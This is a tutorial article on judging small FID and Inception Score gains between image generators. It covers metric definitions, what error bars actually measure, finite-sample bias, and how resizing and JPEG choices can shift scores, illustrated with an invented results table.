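# Judging small gains in FID and Inception Score when generative models are compared with few training runs

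## FID, the Inception Score and the claim of a small gain

Researchers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception Score to compare image generators, which are neural networks that turn random numbers into pictures like those in a training collection. Each score summarizes a large set of generated pictures in one number. A lower FID is better, as is a higher Inception Score. FID has replaced the older Inception Score in most work, and Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, call it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation. They note that most papers report one FID value from one trained network, and that a difference of half a unit is enough to reorder a leaderboard. Writers and readers of such papers must decide whether a gain of that size comes from the new method or from luck in one training run.

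### Generators, recipes and seeds

Most generators in this literature are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion and flow models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images from random noise, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which gives the generator its training signal. Diffusion and flow models, which have no discriminator, are trained on real images mixed with random noise and learn to undo the mixing. They make a new image by starting from pure noise and refining it step by step.

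A *recipe* is everything that defines a training run except its random draws: the architecture (the network's layout), the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the data, the optimiser settings and the length of training. Each training run follows the recipe once and produces one network. It starts the network's weights at random values and uses the images in random order, and for a diffusion or flow model it also mixes fresh noise into the images at every step. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these draws, so changing it gives a different network from the same recipe. The *sampling seed* fixes the random inputs from which the trained network generates images, so changing it gives different images from the same network.

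Few papers vary the training seed, because each new seed requires a full training run, whereas a new sampling seed only requires generating the images again. A reported FID therefore usually comes from one training seed, although the claim based on it is nearly always about the method.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human annotators, whose verdicts varied with the set-up of the task and shifted drastically once they received feedback on their mistakes. The score relies on Inception, a network that classifies photographs. Its training data come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and for any picture it outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class. The formula is

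$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x* is a generated image and *y* is a class label. The classifier assigns the probabilities *p(y|x)* to each image, and *p(y)* is the average of those probabilities over all generated images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far *p(y|x)* is from *p(y)*. It sums *p(y|x)* · ln(*p(y|x)* / *p(y)*) over the classes and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. 𝔼 denotes the average over images. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

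Salimans and colleagues wanted each generated image to contain a recognisable object, so *p(y|x)* should concentrate on few classes, and they wanted the images to vary, so *p(y)* should spread over many. A classifier with only two classes shows how the formula rewards both. If the classifier is certain of every image and labels half of them cats and half dogs, each image has probabilities (1, 0) or (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is ln 2 for each image, and the score is 2. If the classifier is only 90 percent sure each time, the score drops to about 1.44. If it is certain that every image is a cat, the average equals each image's own probabilities and the score is 1, however good the cats are. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000 by the same reasoning, as *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows.

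The Inception Score needs many images because part of it measures variety. Salimans and colleagues advised using about 50,000. Researchers conventionally split these into ten groups of 5,000, compute the score for each group, and report the mean and standard deviation of the ten results.

The formula for the Inception Score does not include real images. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) points out that a generator can reach a perfect score by making one convincing picture per class over and over.

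### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring the real images in. The comparison does not run pixel by pixel. Both sets of images go through the Inception-v3 version of the classifier, and the computation keeps the output of its last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers per image from which the network goes on to predict a class. These numbers are the image's *features*. FID then measures how far apart the two clouds of features lie:

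$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The vector *m* is the mean of the generated images' features, and *C* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The subscript *w* (for "world") marks the same quantities for the real images. The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is squared here. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the power ½ denotes a matrix square root, a matrix that gives *C C<sub>w</sub>* when multiplied by itself. The first term compares the centres of the two clouds, and the second compares their spread and orientation. The formula gives the square of a distance, and papers report this squared value as FID.

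To compute FID, Heusel and colleagues first passed the entire set of real training images through Inception-v3 and computed *m<sub>w</sub>* and *C<sub>w</sub>*, the *reference statistics*. They then generated 50,000 images with the network under test, passed them through the same classifier, computed *m* and *C*, and put all four quantities into the formula. The covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 50,000 images. FID computed from any finite set of images is also biased, and the bias can differ from one model to another.

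The formula treats both clouds as Gaussians, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Heusel and colleagues reasoned that two distributions are the same when the averages of all suitable functions of the data agree. For practical reasons, they kept only the first two sets of averages, the mean and the covariance. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, meaning roughly that it makes no further assumptions, but real features may not be Gaussian. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) explains that for two Gaussians, the formula equals the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For other shapes, the formula gives a lower bound, so the true distance can be larger.

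With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand:

$$\mathrm{FID} = (m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$$

where σ and σ<sub>w</sub> are the standard deviations of the generated and the real values. Suppose four real images have the feature values 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation 2. Four generated images have the values 4, 4, 6 and 6, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Then

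FID = (5 − 4)² + (1 − 2)² = 1 + 1 = 2.

The trace term of the full formula gives the same second part: 1 + 4 − 2·√(1·4) = 1.

Generated values of 2, 2, 8 and 8 have mean 5 and standard deviation 3, so the FID is again 2, although these images vary too much and the earlier ones varied too little. Values of 1.17, 4, 4 and 6.83 have mean 4 and standard deviation 2 after rounding, so the FID is 0, although none of them matches a real value. Lowering every value in the first generated set by 0.01 reduces its mean to 4.99 and the FID by one percent, to 1.98.

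Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, which included adding blur, noise or black rectangles and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. This is good evidence that a large rise in FID goes with visible damage. But the damage was severe, with even the mildest Gaussian noise making up a quarter of the blended picture, so the evidence doesn't extend to FID changes of one or two percent. Dufour and colleagues note that FID can shift because of differences too small to perceive.

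### Goodhart's law

People try to improve both FID and the Inception Score, so *Goodhart's law* applies to them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Here the law means that a measure becomes less reliable once people select or optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the slogan. The law affects comparisons of image generators in two ways.

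Selecting the best result on a noisy score tends to exaggerate the gain. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and write it as *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the measured value and *G* the true one. Picking the largest *M* tends to select for lucky noise as well as a large *G*. Let *G* be the true gain of a new loss, averaged over all possible seeds. If the true gains of many candidate ideas follow a bell curve centered on zero and as wide as that of the noise, then on average half of any measured gain is noise, and a measured improvement of 2 percent corresponds to an expected true improvement of 1 percent. This can happen without any dishonesty. If a team tries five variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline and keeps the best, the winner will look better than their common average by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise.

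Researchers use these scores to make choices well before the final comparison. Heusel and colleagues themselves treated a falling FID as a sign of stable training when they set learning rates, and they ended training when the FID of the best models stopped falling. Barratt and Sharma found it not uncommon for researchers to use the Inception Score to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which architecture to use.

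The law also applies because the scores are imperfect measures of image quality, and it would apply even if they had no noise. Barratt and Sharma gave an extreme demonstration. They took images from an ordinary GAN and adjusted the pixels to make the classifier more certain of a chosen class, cycling through all 1,000 classes. The altered images had an Inception Score of 900, when the best published scores were on the order of 10, but they looked no more natural than before.

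FID has since become a direct training target. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) describes using the Fréchet distance as a training loss, and *AdvFD* (2026) addresses a problem it calls "Fréchet hacking", in which such training leaves mismatches that a fixed feature network does not detect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often the gap is very large. Further optimization is useless for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful to it in the strong form.

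More training runs average out the noise, but they don't change the gap between the score and the quality of the images, so that gap needs a different remedy.

### An invented results table

In this invented example, a team proposes a new loss and compares it with a baseline in three architectures (A, B and C) on two datasets (X and Y). Each of the six combinations of architecture and dataset is a *cell*. Each cell has two arms, the baseline and the new loss, and the team trains one network per arm.

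| Cell | Architecture | Dataset | Fall in FID with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 2.0% |
| 2 | A | Y | 1.1% |
| 3 | B | X | 3.4% |
| 4 | B | Y | −0.4% (worse) |
| 5 | C | X | 0.8% |
| 6 | C | Y | 2.6% |

In cell 1, the baseline scores 15.0 and the new loss 14.7, and the team reports ±0.06 for each. The team got that figure by generating new images from the two trained networks with several sampling seeds. The figure is realistic, because 0.06 is 0.4 percent of 15, about the spread that Dufour and colleagues measured when they generated new images from fixed flow models.

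An abstract could truthfully report these results as a lower FID in five of six settings, by 1.6 percent on average, and add that the gain in cell 1 is five times the printed error. One run per arm is also common practice, although in the paper that introduced FID, Heusel and colleagues repeated each training eight times on the image datasets and plotted the mean with the best and worst run.

Lucic and colleagues list what can change a score while the algorithm stays the same: the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the random seed, the dataset, and the computing budget for tuning. They conclude that a comparison needs a summary of the distribution of results and not the best one alone. Applied to the invented table, their list and the two sides of Goodhart's law lead to these questions:

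1. What did the team vary to obtain ±0.06, and what did it hold fixed?
2. Did it compute both scores alike, with the same number of images, the same reference statistics and the same image processing? If the networks are diffusion or flow models, did it treat the guidance scale, a sampling setting that pushes images towards their class label, in the same way for both?
3. How far would the baseline's 15.0 move if the team trained the same recipe again with a new training seed?
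4. Do the two arms differ only in the loss, and did the baseline receive as much tuning as the new method?
5. Can six cells with one run per arm support a general claim, and how should a reader combine five gains and one loss?
6. Would people prefer the images at 14.7 to those at 15.0, and do other measures agree with FID?
7. Which runs, settings and datasets did the team try and leave out of the table?

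## What the number after the ± covers

The team in the invented example printed ±0.06 after both FIDs in cell 1. In papers on image generation, ± has no fixed meaning, so this figure may not be the method's margin of error. Its meaning depends on how the team obtained several scores, how many it obtained, and which formula it used to calculate the figure from them.

Researchers commonly obtain the scores in one of four ways:

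| Scores come from | What changes between scores | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of one image set | Which of the images enter the calculation | The network and its images |
| Fresh image sets | The sampling seed | The network |
| Bootstrap resamples | How often each existing image counts | The network and its images |
| Retrained networks | The training seed | The recipe |

The *resampling spread* is the standard deviation of the score across fresh image sets from one network. The *retraining spread* is the standard deviation across networks trained with the same recipe but different training seeds. A claim that a new loss beats a baseline needs the retraining spread, because anyone who adopts the loss will train a new network with it.

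Readers can look for an explanation of the ± first in the caption of the results table, then in the paragraph on evaluation and the appendix. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors which source of variability their error bars capture. Published code can also show what the ± covers. If the evaluation script loads one saved network several times, the ± covers only sampling seeds. When neither the paper nor the code explains the figure, it is reasonable to assume that it comes from a single network, since authors who trained several are likely to mention it.

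### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Dufour and colleagues trained 25 networks with one recipe and averaged each network's FID over ten image sets. The 25 averages have a mean of 34.74 and a standard deviation of 0.438. A paper could truthfully print this result in three ways:

| Printed result | Figure after the ± | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 34.74 ± 0.44 | Standard deviation | 0.438 |
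| 34.74 ± 0.09 | Standard error of the mean | 0.438 / √25 |
| 34.74 ± 0.18 | Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 2.06 × 0.438 / √25 |

The standard deviation describes how far the scores of individual networks typically lie from their mean. Training more networks gives a more accurate estimate of this spread but doesn't reduce it. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as more networks are trained. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the recipe's true mean in 95 percent of repetitions. Its half-width is the standard error multiplied by a factor from Student's t distribution, which is 2.06 for 25 scores and 4.30 for three. The half-width is therefore about 0.4 standard deviations for 25 scores and 2.5 for three.

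Confusing these figures leads to wrong conclusions. If someone trains one more network and it scores 34.4, that is an ordinary result for the unchanged recipe, because it is less than one standard deviation below the mean. It might look like an improvement because it lies well outside 34.74 ± 0.18, but that interval is suited to judging the recipe's average, not a single new run.

All three formulas also work on scores from a single network. In the same experiment, the standard deviation across fresh image sets from one network was only 0.137. Readers therefore need the caption to specify whether a "standard deviation" is across training runs or across image sets from one network.

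### The Inception Score convention

For the Inception Score, a ± usually comes from this procedure:

1. Generate 50,000 images with one trained network and run the classifier on each.
2. Cut the images into ten chunks of 5,000.
3. Within each chunk, average the class probabilities of the 5,000 images to get that chunk's own *p(y)*.
4. Apply the Inception Score formula to each chunk with its own *p(y)*, which gives ten scores.
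5. Print the mean of the ten scores, followed by ± and their standard deviation.

All ten scores come from the same network, so their spread doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced a much lower score. Even a set of real photographs gets a ±, although there is no generator to retrain. Barratt and Sharma applied the procedure to 50,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and got 9.74 ± 0.15 with one version of the classifier.

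The number after the ± describes how much the score varies between sets of 5,000 images, but the printed mean is an average over ten such sets. If a generator scored 9.74 ± 0.15, a fresh set of 50,000 images from it would typically move the mean by about 0.15 / √10, or 0.05. The convention overstates the sampling error of the mean by a factor of about three and leaves out the error from training.

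This reasoning assumes the images are in random order. If a team generates them class by class and splits them into chunks in that order, each chunk contains only some of the classes. Its *p(y)* is then too narrow, and the score drops.

The number of chunks changes the score itself. Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 images as a single chunk and got 9.915. Splitting the same images into two chunks gave a mean of 9.909, and splitting them into 20 gave 9.814. The fall from one chunk to 20 is 1.0 percent, about as large as some of the gains in the invented table. The standard deviation was 0.002 with two chunks and 0.222 with 20, partly because small chunks vary more and partly because two scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

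The score falls because each image in a smaller chunk has more weight in the average it is compared with, so the divergence tends to be smaller. In a chunk of one image, the average equals the image's own probabilities, so the divergence is zero and the score is 1 for any image. Even 5,000 images amount to only five per class for a classifier with 1,000 classes, which Barratt and Sharma consider too few for a good estimate of *p(y)*. They propose computing *p(y)* once over all the images and dropping the exponential, so that the average score across chunks no longer depends on how the images are divided. Inception Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same number of chunks and the same chunk size.

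### Fresh image sets and the lowest of three scores

A team can measure the resampling spread directly by generating the whole image set again. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) did this in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* for EDM, their set of design choices for diffusion models. They report that FID typically varies randomly by about ±2 percent, but do not say whether this is a standard deviation or a range. To reduce the effect of this variation, they computed FID three times in each experiment and reported the minimum.

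According to the instructions that Karras and colleagues published with their code, each of the three scores uses a different set of images, and every image has its own sampling seed. The seeds run from 0 to 49,999 for the first set, 50,000 to 99,999 for the second, and 100,000 to 149,999 for the third. All three sets come from the same saved network, so the repetition captures variation from sampling but not from training.

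The lowest of three scores is, on average, lower than the score from a single evaluation of the same network. Within the EDM paper this does little harm, since each experiment got three draws and the advantage roughly cancels. But when a later paper copies the number into a table beside its own single evaluation, or beside an average, the copied score has a small advantage unrelated to the method. Karras and colleagues disclosed the rule, so a reader comparing a new model with EDM can apply it to both. Several of their figures also mark the range between the highest and lowest scores.

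On the smaller datasets, they also saved a snapshot of the network after every 2.5 million training images, up to 200 million, and reported the one with the lowest FID among about 80 from a single training run. A ± computed afterwards from new images generated by the chosen snapshot would not include the effect of this selection.

### Bootstrap error bars on FID

The bootstrap estimates the resampling spread without generating new images. Given 30,000 generated images, for example, a program draws 30,000 times at random, putting each image back before drawing the next. The new set contains some images several times and leaves out about 37 percent of them. The program computes FID on this set, repeats the procedure many times, and takes the standard deviation of the FID values.

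In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) used this method for a new training loss for text-to-image models. Training one of their networks for 400,000 steps took one to two days on four data-centre GPUs, and they could not feasibly repeat the training with several seeds. They drew 100 resamples from 30,000 generated images and held the features of the real images fixed. The resulting standard deviations range from 0.10 to 0.17, for FIDs between 16.65 and 27.77.

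These figures are about 0.6 percent of the FID. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so with 50,000 images it should be a little under 0.5 percent, close to the 0.4 percent that Dufour and colleagues measured by generating fresh sets with other networks on other data. This agreement is a reason to trust the bootstrap as an estimate of the resampling spread. The bootstrap cannot estimate anything more because every resample comes from the same trained network, a limitation that Hemmat and colleagues state.

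A bootstrap error bar can also be an interval. In *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) resampled 49,000 generated and 49,000 training images ten times. They reported the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the ten FIDs as a 95 percent confidence interval. Ten scores are few for a 95 percent interval. The two percentiles lie close to the lowest and highest scores, and an eleventh resample would fall between those two scores in only 9 of 11 cases, or 82 percent. The interval can also be biased upward, because each resample has fewer distinct images than the full set and FID tends to be higher with fewer images.

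Neither problem undermines their main result on CIFAR-10, where FID fell from about 5.88 to 2.55. Error bars without retraining are also more suitable here than they would be for a new loss, because Jeffrey guidance steers an already trained diffusion model. Both arms used the same diffusion network, so luck in training it could not have favoured either. The interval does not show whether the gain would be as large with another network.

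### Retrained networks

One paper can contain several kinds of ±. She, Su and Wang (2026), in *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching*, trained flow models that start from a rough statistical summary of the data instead of pure noise. For their best model of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they generated images with five sampling seeds and then trained a second network from scratch:

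| Steps per image | One sampling seed, main table | Five sampling seeds, first network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.88 | 2.958 ± 0.032 | 2.994 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 1.136 ± 0.017 | 1.125 |
| 51 | 0.75 | 0.772 ± 0.011 | 0.747 |

The second network is useful evidence that the first was not a fluke, but two networks are too few to estimate how much scores vary with retraining. The ± in the table covers only variation between sampling seeds. It applies to the five-seed means, not to the scores in the paper's main table, which are roughly two to three standard deviations lower. Writing "0.75 ± 0.011" would therefore pair a main-table score with the ± for a five-seed mean.

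Elsewhere in the paper, She and colleagues compare settings of a smaller MNIST model, where the ± is a standard deviation over three to five training seeds. Two of the results are 2.60 ± 0.22 and 2.38 ± 0.11. These deviations are 8 and 5 percent of the mean, compared with about 1.4 percent for the five sampling seeds at 51 steps. The models differ in size and length of training, so the gap can't be attributed to retraining alone. Still, a reader who applied the 1.4 percent figure to the smaller model's results would greatly underestimate their spread. The results on CIFAR-10, a shrunken ImageNet and celebrity faces come from single training runs. On the shrunken ImageNet, their model scored 8.76 at 51 steps and the closest earlier method scored 9.02, a 3 percent difference that they sensibly describe as a tie.

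GAN papers also differ in what their reported spread covers. Salimans and colleagues recommended a ten-chunk procedure for the Inception Score that evaluates one trained GAN, so its spread excludes variation between training runs. The bands in the FID plots of Heusel and colleagues include that variation, but they run from the best of eight runs to the worst. For eight draws from a normal distribution, that range averages about 2.8 standard deviations, so treating half of it as one standard deviation would overestimate the spread by about 40 percent.

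### What ±0.06 means in the first cell

In cell 1, the ±0.06 after the scores of 15.0 and 14.7 is a standard deviation over fresh image sets from one network. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.06^2} \approx 0.085$$

and the gap of 0.3 is about 3.5 times as large. With bell-shaped errors, chance would produce a gap of that size less than once in 2,000 comparisons. Had the team printed the half-width of a 95 percent interval from many image sets, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the ratio about 7, with the same "±0.06" on the page.

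The arithmetic is correct for the two trained networks. The network trained with the new loss almost certainly has a lower FID than the baseline network. The team's claim, however, is about the two losses, and each loss could have produced many other networks. With one network and one image set per arm, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2\,(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sample}}^2)}$$

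where σ<sub>sample</sub> is the resampling spread and σ<sub>train</sub> is the retraining spread after sampling noise has been averaged out. This assumes that both arms have the same spreads. The ratio of 3.5 follows only if σ<sub>train</sub> is zero, that is, if every training run with the same recipe ends at exactly the same FID.

Generating more images makes the reading more misleading. If the team averaged 100 image sets per network, the standard error of each score would fall from 0.06 to 0.006, and the same gap would look like 35 standard deviations. The team would know the FIDs of its two networks very precisely but learn nothing new about the loss. Dufour and colleagues also note that ten times as many samples from one network shrink the sampling noise by a factor of 3.2 but do not change the differences between networks.

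The ORCA experiments contain a real example of this mistake. Hemmat and colleagues report two runs of their own method with the same nominal configuration, with FIDs of 17.32 and 16.76. The bootstrap error for the better run is ±0.10. If the other run has the same error, the two scores are about four standard deviations apart, further than the two arms in cell 1, even though both runs use the same method. The set-ups may have differed in some unnoticed way, and a single pair of runs cannot establish a spread. ORCA's lead over its strongest rival at the same training length is 1.92, more than three times the gap between the two runs, so it is much less exposed to this problem than a gain of 0.3 would be.

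Cell 1 is missing σ<sub>train</sub>. If FID varies about three times as much with retraining as with resampling, as it did for Dufour and colleagues, the gap of 0.3 is about one standard deviation instead of 3.5.

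## Checking that both scores were computed the same way

The gap of 0.3 in cell 1 is meaningful only if the team measured 15.0 and 14.7 in the same way. Before computing the score, a program generates images with particular sampling settings, saves them, and resizes them for the Inception network. A change in any of these steps, or in the reference statistics, can move the score by more than 2 percent even if the trained generative model stays the same. This shift is systematic, so repeating the evaluation with more sampling or training seeds will not reveal it.

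### Why FID falls as the number of images grows

FID computed from a finite set of images is too high on average. A perfect generator, whose images follow the same distribution as the real ones, has a true FID of 0. But the mean and covariance of any finite image set differ slightly from the true values, and because FID is a squared distance, these errors can only raise the score above zero. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, demonstrated this on the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source. With 10,000 images, the FID between the two sets was about 8.1 and still falling towards zero as more images were added. They also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

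Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out how the bias depends on the number of images, *N*. Each average that goes into FID has a random error with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/*N*. FID is a curved function of these averages, so its expansion contains one term with the error and another with the squared error. Over many image sets the first term averages out, but the second does not:

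$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} + \text{smaller terms}$$

The constant *K* depends on the generator. In the one-feature version of FID, if the feature values are normally distributed, *K* is σ² + σσ<sub>w</sub>/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the generated values and σ<sub>w</sub> that of the real ones. In the earlier example, the real values have a standard deviation of 2, and two generators with standard deviations of 1 and 3 both have a true FID of 2. *K* is 2 for the first generator and 12 for the second, so with 100 images they score 2.02 and 2.12 on average. The less varied generator looks 5 percent better, although both scores use the same number of images.

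Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 features in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. The scores hardly varied between repetitions, so a small reported ± would not have revealed the error. Chong and Forsyth found that the FID ranking of two real GANs, trained independently with the same architecture, changed with the number of images, *N*. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by ordinary FID at any fixed *N*.

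### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Chong and Forsyth proposed estimating FID<sub>∞</sub>, the score that an unlimited number of images would give:

1. Generate a pool of 50,000 images.
2. Choose 15 image counts, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each count, pick that many images at random from the pool and compute FID.
4. Plot the 15 scores against 1/*N* and fit a straight line.
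5. Read off the line's value at 1/*N* = 0.

With only two scores, the fit is simple arithmetic. Suppose the baseline in cell 1 scored 15.6 with 25,000 images and 15.0 with 50,000. Halving 1/*N* lowered the score by 0.6, so reducing 1/*N* to zero would lower it by another 0.6, to an estimated 14.4.

Chong and Forsyth tested the method by predicting the FID at 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were close to the values they computed directly. The predictions were steadier when they drew the generator's random inputs from a Sobol sequence, whose points cover the space more evenly than random draws. The Inception Score, which is too low for small sets, is also linear in 1/*N*, so the same extrapolation works.

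In October 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved how quickly the errors shrink. Their proofs assume Gaussian features and known reference statistics. For *d* features and *n* images, and leaving out constant factors, the errors are:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | √(*d*/*n*) + *d*²/*n* |
| Extrapolation with a straight line | √(*d*/*n*) + *d*³/*n*² |
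| Their new estimator | √(*d*/*n*) |

No method can improve on √(*d*/*n*) by more than a constant factor. The extra terms in the first two rows come from bias. For ordinary FID, the number of images needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with *d*², which is about four million for Inception's 2,048 features. Because these rates omit constants, four million is not a literal image requirement.

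Since real features are not exactly Gaussian, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on seven generators trained on ImageNet. They did not know the true FIDs, so they used estimates from 300,000 images per generator in their place. The average errors were:

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | Straight-line extrapolation | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
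| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The new estimator is the most accurate at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000, because it uses 60 percent of the images for a first rough estimate of the covariance, and 6,000 images are too few for that.

These results help to judge Chong and Forsyth's warning. Scores from 10,000 and 50,000 images would differ by about 3 for the same network, so they can't be compared. When every generator was scored on 50,000 images, however, the error of 0.63 had a standard deviation of only 0.027 across the seven generators. Most of the bias therefore cancels when both arms use 50,000 images, and the remainder, typically about 0.04, is too small to explain the gap of 0.3 in cell 1. For models with an FID of 1 or 2, though, 0.04 is 2 to 4 percent of the score. The remainder could also be larger between generators that differ more in variety, since these seven are all strong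 models of one dataset.

Extrapolated and ordinary scores are not comparable. For six of the seven generators, the FID that Chen and colleagues extrapolated from 300,000 images was 0.57 to 0.72 below the published one. The GAN StyleGAN-XL, for example, had a published score of 2.30 at 256 × 256 pixels and an extrapolated score of 1.58. A team that extrapolated its own score but copied the baseline's would appear to gain about 0.6 even if its model were no better. For the seventh generator, the 64 × 64 version of StyleGAN-XL, the extrapolated score was higher than the published one, at 1.94 against 1.51. Correcting finite-sample bias should lower the score, so some other part of the evaluation probably differed.

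In an extreme case, Wu and Summa (2026) generated two sets of 100 images with Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, changing only the sampling seeds, and measured an FID of 115 between them (*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*). With unlimited images, the FID would be 0. The features of 100 images can vary in at most 99 independent directions out of 2,048, so the Gaussians fitted to the two sets are nearly flat and extend in largely different directions.

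### Resizing and file formats

Inception takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the evaluation software has to resize images of any other size. To shrink an image properly, a program must first blur it, using a wider blur the more the image shrinks. Otherwise fine detail such as hair turns into false, jagged patterns, an error called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two widely used FID programs, one written for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, cause aliasing because they resize with a fixed-width filter.

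They measured the effect on FFHQ, which has 70,000 photographs of faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, and on images from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on it. For the first two columns of scores below, they always resized the reference photographs with the properly blurred bicubic method. For the last column, they resized both the reference photographs and the generated images with the method named in the row.

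| Resizing method | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, reference fixed | StyleGAN2, both sides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, proper blur | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear, proper blur | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| PyTorch bilinear, fixed filter | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

A team can cause the jump from 2.98 to 7.45 by downloading reference statistics from one group and processing its own images with a different library. Using the same method for the reference images and the generated ones avoids the jump, but the PyTorch score is still 8 percent lower than the score computed with proper blurring. Parmar and colleagues infer that good resizing preserves more information and so makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated images.

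Even when both arms are scored with the same program, the choice of program can determine whether one looks better. *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022), the guide to the Clean-FID software, lists scores from older programs beside scores from Clean-FID, which resizes images properly. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, two variants of StyleGAN2 scored 4.09 and 4.10 with the older method and 4.20 and 4.29 with Clean-FID. The difference grew from almost nothing to 2 percent, as large as the gain in cell 1. A single model's score can change much more, as when one StyleGAN2 network for CIFAR-10 went from 11.07 to 12.96. Clean-FID can also reproduce the older programs' scores to within about 0.00002, so a team can easily score both arms each way and check whether a small gain appears with both methods.

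Saving images as JPEGs also affects FID, because compression discards detail that people hardly notice but that changes the Inception features. Parmar and colleagues compared FFHQ photographs at 256 × 256 pixels with JPEG copies of them. The FID was 0.23 at JPEG quality 100, 6.08 at quality 90 and 20.96 at quality 75, the default in a common Python image library. Saving as PNG only rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which changed FID by less than 0.01.

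Compression can also improve a score. The photographs in LSUN Churches, a collection of church exteriors, are JPEG files of quality 75. A StyleGAN2 network trained on them had an FID of 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved its output as PNG, and 3.48 when they saved it as JPEG at quality 87. The generator had learned to reproduce only some of the compression marks in its training data, and saving the output as JPEG added more. The FID improved by 13 percent with no change to the network, while the largest gain in the invented table is 3.4 percent.

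A published comparison of image-translation methods, which can, for instance, turn horses into zebras, had this problem because it scored two methods on JPEG files. Parmar and colleagues retrained both and saved the new images as PNG. The score of one, DRIT, fell from 140.0 to 99.6, while the scores of the methods they rescored without retraining changed by at most about 3. Retraining may account for part of DRIT's fall.

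Researchers can make the same mistakes when preparing training images. Kang, Shin and Park (2022) describe a rounding error from converting the images to HDF5, a file format that loads faster. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 × 256 pixels in several ways and trained three StyleGAN2 networks on each version. The average FID was 6.21 with proper blurring and 5.08 with TensorFlow's default method. They suspect that the properly resized photographs keep more detail, which makes them harder to imitate. If the two arms of a cell used differently prepared training images, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the loss.

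### Reference images and class labels

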